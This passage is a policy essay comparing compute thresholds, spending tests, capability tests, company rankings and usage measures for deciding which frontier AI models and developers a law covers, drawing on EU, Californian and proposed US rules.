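AI has none of these advantages yet. Epoch's May 2026 count included about 15 models between 10^25 and 10^26. If they were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, one or two would fall between 8 × 10^25 and 10^26. Even four models there would be weak evidence of a cluster, because chance alone would produce at least that many about one time in 20. The estimates are also too rough to reveal one, since a real cluster at 9 × 10^25 would appear spread from about 4 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, on both sides of the threshold.

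Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier (2010), of the French statistics office, found that the drop at 50 employees was much smaller in payroll declarations than in tax records. Some firms may therefore have changed the number of employees they reported rather than the number they employed. AI developers could make the same kind of adjustment, because they estimate their own training compute and the Commission allows a 30% margin. If totals cluster below 10^25, regulators will need to check whether developers are training smaller models or only reporting lower estimates.

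The Commission is in the best position to look for a cluster of models just below the threshold, but notifications alone will not reveal one, because providers have to notify it only about models above 10^25 FLOP. It would also have to request the compute figures that providers of closed models in the lower tier must keep in their documentation. Open-source providers do not have to keep that documentation, so some of the models closest to the threshold could still be missing.

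## Other ways to decide which models a law covers

American and foreign rules for frontier AI ask developers to do much the same things, CSIS found, but they differ over which models to include. Since 2025, researchers, companies and campaigners have proposed several alternatives to the American threshold of 10^26 operations. Two invented models make the proposals easier to compare:

- The **strong model** took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train and is among the best in the world at finding software vulnerabilities. Its developer earns $5 billion a year from AI, spends $3 billion a year on AI research and has never trained a larger model.
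- The **ordinary model** took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and is well behind the leaders on every test. Its developer earns $200 million a year, spends $400 million a year on AI research and has raised $1.5 billion from investors.

A law on catastrophic risk should focus more on the strong model than on the ordinary one. But the three state laws give the strong model's developer no duties and the ordinary model's developer a few. The EU presumes that both models belong in its upper tier, though the ordinary model's developer could contest that.

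| Rule | Covers the strong model? | Covers the ordinary model? |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10^26 | No | Yes |
| Training compute above 10^25, large developers only | Yes | No |
| Dangerous abilities found in tests | Yes, if the tests work | No |
| Abilities close to those of the best models | Yes | No |
| Developer spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research | Yes | No |
| Developer is one of the five moving fastest | Probably | No |
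| Number of users | Only if it is popular | Only if it is popular |
| Compute above 10^25, then capability tests | Yes | Only until the tests clear it |

The table makes the alternatives look better than they are, because its cases are hard ones for a compute threshold. Each alternative gets other cases wrong, and several give an answer later or cost more to use.

### The case for a plain compute line

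About a month after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended compute thresholds as "the best tool we have to reduce the burden of AI regulation". A company that will never spend tens of millions of dollars on a training run knows, without hiring a lawyer or running safety tests, that a 10^26 threshold doesn't apply to it. Under a law based on capabilities, the same company might have to test its model to learn that it has no other duties.

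*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) notes that governments can also see which companies are scaling up, because large pretraining runs need scarce chips and a great deal of energy. Governments can use scaling laws to predict roughly how capable the next models will be, and prepare for them. According to the paper, however, these benefits depend on pretraining remaining the main source of progress.

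Counting compute is also getting harder. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), pretraining took about 99% of a model's training compute when governments first adopted thresholds. By mid-2025, industry observers estimated that training after pretraining took 10% to 20%, and they expected that share to grow.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask what happens if a model keeps learning after release, which current laws barely address. If all the computation used to run such a model counted as training, any popular one would eventually become a frontier model. A model with 100 billion active parameters that generated a trillion tokens a day would use 2 × 10^23 FLOP a day and pass 10^26 FLOP in about 500 days, even if it had learned very little.

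The other question is how to treat models that AI helped design. Suppose a model above the threshold discovers a more efficient design, and its developer uses that design to train a successor below the threshold. A law could treat the successor as a frontier model because a frontier model designed it, but lawmakers would then have to decide how much human help with the design would exempt the successor, and whether the law also covers the successor's own successors. States with identical thresholds could answer these questions differently.

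None of this matters to a company whose largest model took 10^23 FLOP to train, and most developers are in that position. The case for a compute threshold still holds for them, but it is much weaker for strong models that took relatively little compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics in 2024 but almost certainly would have fallen outside SB 1047.

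### A lower line for large developers

In its *Advanced AI Framework* of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed federal duties for developers of models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train. The duties would apply to these developers only if they also earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The financial condition corrects two weaknesses in SB 53's revenue test. It counts only revenue from AI, so grocery sales would not make a supermarket chain with a small AI laboratory qualify. A company can also meet the condition through its spending, which brings in a start-up that has raised billions but sells very little.

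The compute condition excludes fewer companies. Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10^25 operations at about $7 million, so a company with a $1 billion research budget could pay for more than 140 training runs of that size. The condition mainly exempts large companies that build products on other people's models or train only small models themselves.

A law can set a low compute threshold without requiring full paperwork for every model. Under Anthropic's framework, a covered developer publishes a risk report every six months, but it needs a new system card only when a model is materially more capable than its earlier models in one of four risk areas, or has weaker safeguards than a comparable model. If the developer of the strong model also released the ordinary model, it would normally not need a new card for the ordinary one.

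David Sacks complained that a 10^25 threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He is wrong about small start-ups if the October draft keeps the financial condition from June. His complaint is more plausible for established companies, because AI revenue is growing much faster than inflation and the framework does not define revenue "derived" from AI. A software company that trains its own model and adds it to every product might have to count nearly all its sales as AI revenue.

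Others may suspect Anthropic of writing rules that suit leading laboratories. An outside evaluator and a security programme would cost a company earning $510 million a much larger share of its income than they would cost Anthropic, just as that company was becoming a serious competitor. But a smaller rival would have fewer duties than it does now, because California's law gives it some and Anthropic's framework, which has no lighter tier, gives it none.

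That exemption is also the rule's main weakness, because a company with a $300 million research budget could train the world's best hacking model and have no obligations to the government under this framework. Anthropic accepts that the compute needed for dangerous models may fall and suggests adding a capability threshold later, but the proposal does not yet contain one.

Anthropic's framework defines a critical safety incident in mostly the same words as SB 53, so the July 2026 break-in would still have been reportable only if the clause on deception applied. Unlike SB 53, the framework doesn't require an injury for the theft of model parameters to count as an incident.

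### Testing for dangerous abilities

The Center for Data Innovation argues that the existing thresholds have no strong technical basis. It wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal testing body, to write a definition based on the capabilities that could cause the harms these laws address. CAISI would consult companies and update the definition regularly. By contrast, a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, uses the same 10^26 threshold as the states.

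This rule would cover the strong model because it is good at hacking, which is the right reason. But CAISI would have to choose the tests and the pass marks, and the proposal includes neither. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made a similar complaint about OpenAI's plan for federal regulation. It found that the plan gave far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on how to measure models, define thresholds or set up the institutions to assess them.

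A proposed California ballot measure shows how quickly a test named in a law can become useless. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (Oldham, 2026) would require companies to give notice when their systems gain significant new abilities. Until a new state commission wrote its own criteria, one sign of such a gain would be an improvement of at least 20% on any of four benchmarks, including MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

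If that means a 20% increase in the score, a model that already scores above 83.3% can never qualify, because it would need more than 100%. Leading models had passed that level on all four benchmarks before Oldham filed the measure. A weak model that went from 60% to 72% would qualify, so the test would cover companies that were catching up but miss those in the lead. The commission could name newer benchmarks, but it would have to keep doing so.

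Timing is a problem even with good tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect dangerous abilities to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. Bommasani and colleagues add that some duties make no sense once training is over. For example, a developer that learns from its final tests that the law applies can no longer follow rules about choosing its training data.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that if finding a dangerous ability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to test for it. Skipping tests could do more damage than ordinary evasion, because the public depends on developers for most of what it knows about these risks. It is also easier than training a model to fail a test, and much harder to prove.

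CAISI could run the tests itself. Outsiders can repeat a test of a model without the developer's chip records, which they would need to check a compute figure. But CAISI could not test every model, so it would need another rule for choosing which ones to test.

### A definition that moves with the leading models

The Center for Data Innovation recommends the EU's approach, which defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. To apply it, a regulator could cover any general-purpose model that scores within a set margin of the best one. The threshold would then rise without a vote whenever a better model came out.

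This approach reduces legal certainty, because a developer can estimate its own compute before training but can't know what its competitors will release during training. A model that is well within the margin when training starts in January might be well outside it by June.

The threshold could also fall if a law compared models only with others on the market. Under such a law, some weaker models from other companies could have become frontier models for the 19 days in June 2026 when Anthropic withdrew Mythos and Fable. Including withdrawn and unreleased models in the comparison would prevent this, but the regulator would then need test results that developers keep secret.

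A regulator could remove much of the uncertainty by publishing a reference score every three months and judging each model against the score in force when its main training run began. The developer would still have to predict its own model's score, but no longer everyone else's. The reference score might be six months old by the time the model is released, which seems acceptable for a law that aims to cover a small group of leading models.

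Such a rule would be less predictable than a compute threshold, but developers could still plan for it if they knew how the cutoff would change. It would be far more predictable than current federal practice. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models on "unspecified criteria".

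### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies rather than models. In their sample text, a "covered frontier developer" is anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. Because planned spending counts, a company would know before training anything whether the law covered it.

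They argue that many serious risks do not come from any single model. An employee might steal the design of a new algorithm. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model. Or a company might have one model that is very capable of acting on its own but contains no secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that does. Neither is especially dangerous alone, and a law that examines models one at a time would miss the danger of combining them.

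Ball and Ramakrishnan compare drug regulation with financial regulation. US drug regulation focuses on each product, because a pill rarely becomes more dangerous after it ships. Much of financial regulation focuses instead on the firm, because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. An AI service is more like a bank, because its developer can change the model, the safeguards and the surrounding software at any time.

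They also expect a company threshold to need less updating, because the companies at the frontier and the amounts they spend change more slowly than the models do, and are easier for legislators without technical training to follow. The list of companies probably does change more slowly, but this is less clear for spending, since budgets are growing fast.

A spending threshold also raises accounting questions. If a company buys $3 billion worth of chips and spreads the cost over five years, it records $600 million a year, which is below the threshold. Counting the full $3 billion in the first year would put the company far above it. The sample text doesn't specify which figure to use, or how to divide the cost of chips used for research at night and for serving customers during the day.

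Small, efficient laboratories such as DeepSeek are a bigger problem for thresholds based on company size. Bommasani and colleagues noted that even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI could look small by measures such as headcount. AI research spending is a better measure than headcount because it excludes a company's other businesses. But at Heim and Koessler's prices, a company with half the budget required to be covered could still buy the computing for seven training runs of 10^26 operations.

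Oldham's ballot measure tries to avoid depending on any single figure. A company would have to meet at least two of these conditions:

- a valuation above $10 billion, with AI a substantial part of the business
- more than $1 billion raised for AI development
- more than $500 million a year spent on AI research and development
- more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI products
- a system trained with more than 10^26 FLOP
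- more than 500 employees working on AI

No single number would decide whether the law covers a company, so a company could not avoid the law by adjusting one number or be covered because one was unusual. The developer of the ordinary model would meet two conditions, one on the money it has raised and one on the compute it has used.

The company must also have its main AI research site in California, or at least 100 people working on frontier AI there, and it must control a system above a capability threshold set by the commission. Until the commission set that threshold, a system would qualify if it was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, could pass professional exams in three fields, or could work alone for more than 48 hours on complex tasks. If its developer were based in California, the measure would cover the ordinary model at first but probably not later. The strong model would probably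 qualify from the start by passing the exams.

The location test leaves an obvious loophole. A company with its main laboratory in Texas and 99 frontier AI staff in San Francisco would be exempt, even if millions of Californians used its models. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) noted that companies might change their research or investment decisions in response to the measure. It expected the commission and enforcement to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, with the regulated companies paying most of it.

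A California bill introduced in December 2026 by State Senator Josh Becker, with Attorney General Rob Bonta as a sponsor, would apply to companies based on their rank. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), Becker said it would cover the five laboratories moving fastest, but did not name them. The bill would limit the share of computing that leading developers can devote to AI that builds more capable AI. They would also have to wait before using new models to train others, and publish monthly reports for independent evaluators to check.

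Covering a fixed number of companies keeps the regulator's workload steady, which no compute threshold can do. But if the law covers five, there may be seven dangerous laboratories, or only two. The state would also need to measure how fast each company is progressing. If it ranked companies by their public releases, one that kept its best models secret would appear slow, even though the bill is mostly about what companies do internally. If it ranked them by internal progress, it would need confidential data from the sixth and seventh companies as well as the first five. A company could leave the list by slowing down, but that would serve the bill's purpose.

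### Counting users and inference compute

A law could instead cover models based on how widely people use them. The EU already treats 10,000 registered business users as a sign of high impact. This criterion makes sense if lawmakers are worried about dependence, such as thousands of firms relying on a model that then fails. Bommasani and colleagues would also consider the type of use, because a model that helps decide who gets a job or a home can matter more than a popular model used for fun.

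Nobody can count a model's users until it is released, and the developer of an open-weight model may never know how many people use it. A rule based on user numbers would also not cover a strong model that its developer used only in-house.

A law could instead measure inference compute, since extra computation can make a finished model more capable. Ansari finds that the EU's AI Act, President Biden's revoked order and Britain's voluntary code do not address it. But simply adding up a model's inference compute would again measure popularity. The model in the earlier example uses 2 × 10^23 FLOP a day to write a trillion tokens. A criminal whose agents write 10 billion tokens with the same model while attacking a hospital uses 2 × 10^21 FLOP, or 1% of one day's total.

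To notice the attack, someone would have to monitor individual customers. Cloud companies can easily track a few large training jobs, but inference arrives as huge numbers of small requests, many sent by other programs. Monitoring these requests also intrudes much more on people's privacy. Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that 15 could use existing commercial technology. None was adequate against a highly capable state that ran the models itself, and fine-tuning can remove a model's built-in safeguards. These tools may help catch misuse on large commercial services, but they are a poor way to decide which developers a law covers.

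### Compute first, then tests

Bommasani and colleagues base the choice of threshold on a law's purpose. A law meant to protect start-ups can exempt companies with few employees or little revenue. One meant to prevent misuse can classify models by their results on tests of the relevant abilities, and one meant to limit disruption to society can consider how people use the models. A law with several aims may therefore need several thresholds, and Bommasani and colleagues conclude that no single measure is enough.

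Their suggestion that compute works best as a first filter leaves open where to set the threshold. It has to be well below the training compute of the models the filter is meant to find. At 10^26, the strong model is never tested. At 10^25, both models are tested, and the ordinary model's developer pays for a round of testing before the law releases it from further duties.

The regulator would then have more models to examine. At two a week, it would need one to three years to get through the 103 to 306 models that *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projected above 10^25 by the end of 2028. It could let developers run the initial tests and check only a sample itself, but it would then have to trust companies that have a reason to find nothing.

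The law should at least require developers to submit their test results. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether it applied to them. This led to widespread "null compliance", in which outsiders found few of the required disclosures and could not tell whether the companies were exempt or breaking the rule. If every developer above the filter had to file a short notice, including those whose models passed the tests, a missing notice from one of them would show that it had broken the law.

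The filter would still miss a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. A combined rule therefore also needs to let regulators add individual models below the threshold, as the European Commission can.

### Who should change the definition, and how fast

The proposals differ as much over who keeps the definition up to date as over what it should measure.

| Law or proposal | Who reviews or changes it | How often |
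|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The Legislature, on a state department's advice | Advice every year, with no deadline for acting on it |
| Anthropic | A government agency | Review at least once a year |
| Center for Data Innovation | CAISI | Regularly, with no period given |
| Oldham | A new state commission | Every year, within 90 days of a major advance, or at once in an emergency |
| Becker's bill | California's emergency services office, for the limits on computing and waiting times | Every three months |

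The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) listed SB 53's yearly recommendations under "Responsiveness" when he signed the bill, but they can be well out of date by the time a new law passes. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a threshold that was right when it was recommended is three times too high a year later.

If the threshold were updated every three months, it would never be more than about 1.3 times too high. That is close to the 30% error the European Commission allows in developers' own compute estimates, so more frequent updates would add little. Capability tests go out of date less predictably, because one new model can suddenly make a test obsolete.

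Frequent changes are hard on developers, since a training run can last for months. Oldham's measure sensibly would not apply a new capability threshold retroactively, and it would give newly covered companies 90 days to comply. An emergency change would take effect immediately but expire after 180 days unless the commission confirmed it through the normal procedure. Companies could challenge a threshold in court if it didn't give them fair notice of which systems it covered.

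An agency with this much freedom could misuse it, for example by choosing a threshold that singled out a disfavoured company. Anthropic would pair the agency's authority with procedural and judicial safeguards. US courts may also limit that authority, and the Institute for Law & AI points to two reasons. Federal courts no longer apply *Chevron* deference, under which they accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The major questions doctrine also requires clear permission from Congress for agency decisions of great economic or political importance. If Congress wants a federal agency to redefine "frontier model", it should therefore say so explicitly.

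The Trump administration has considered a self-regulatory organisation for the industry. In the version that Lawfare describes, its rules would have the force of law for every frontier developer, and a company could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. Such a body might have better technical staff than a government department and be able to act faster. But someone outside the industry would still have to define which companies are frontier developers, and therefore members, because the leading companies could set the threshold high enough to leave out their own smaller models or low enough to burden their rivals.

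It is probably best to split the job between legislators and a public agency. Legislators would decide what the law is for, which duties it imposes and how far the threshold may move, for example between 10^24 and 10^26. The agency would set the threshold within that range every few months and publish its reasons. It could raise the threshold immediately, because that only removes duties, but would have to give notice before lowering it, except in an emergency.
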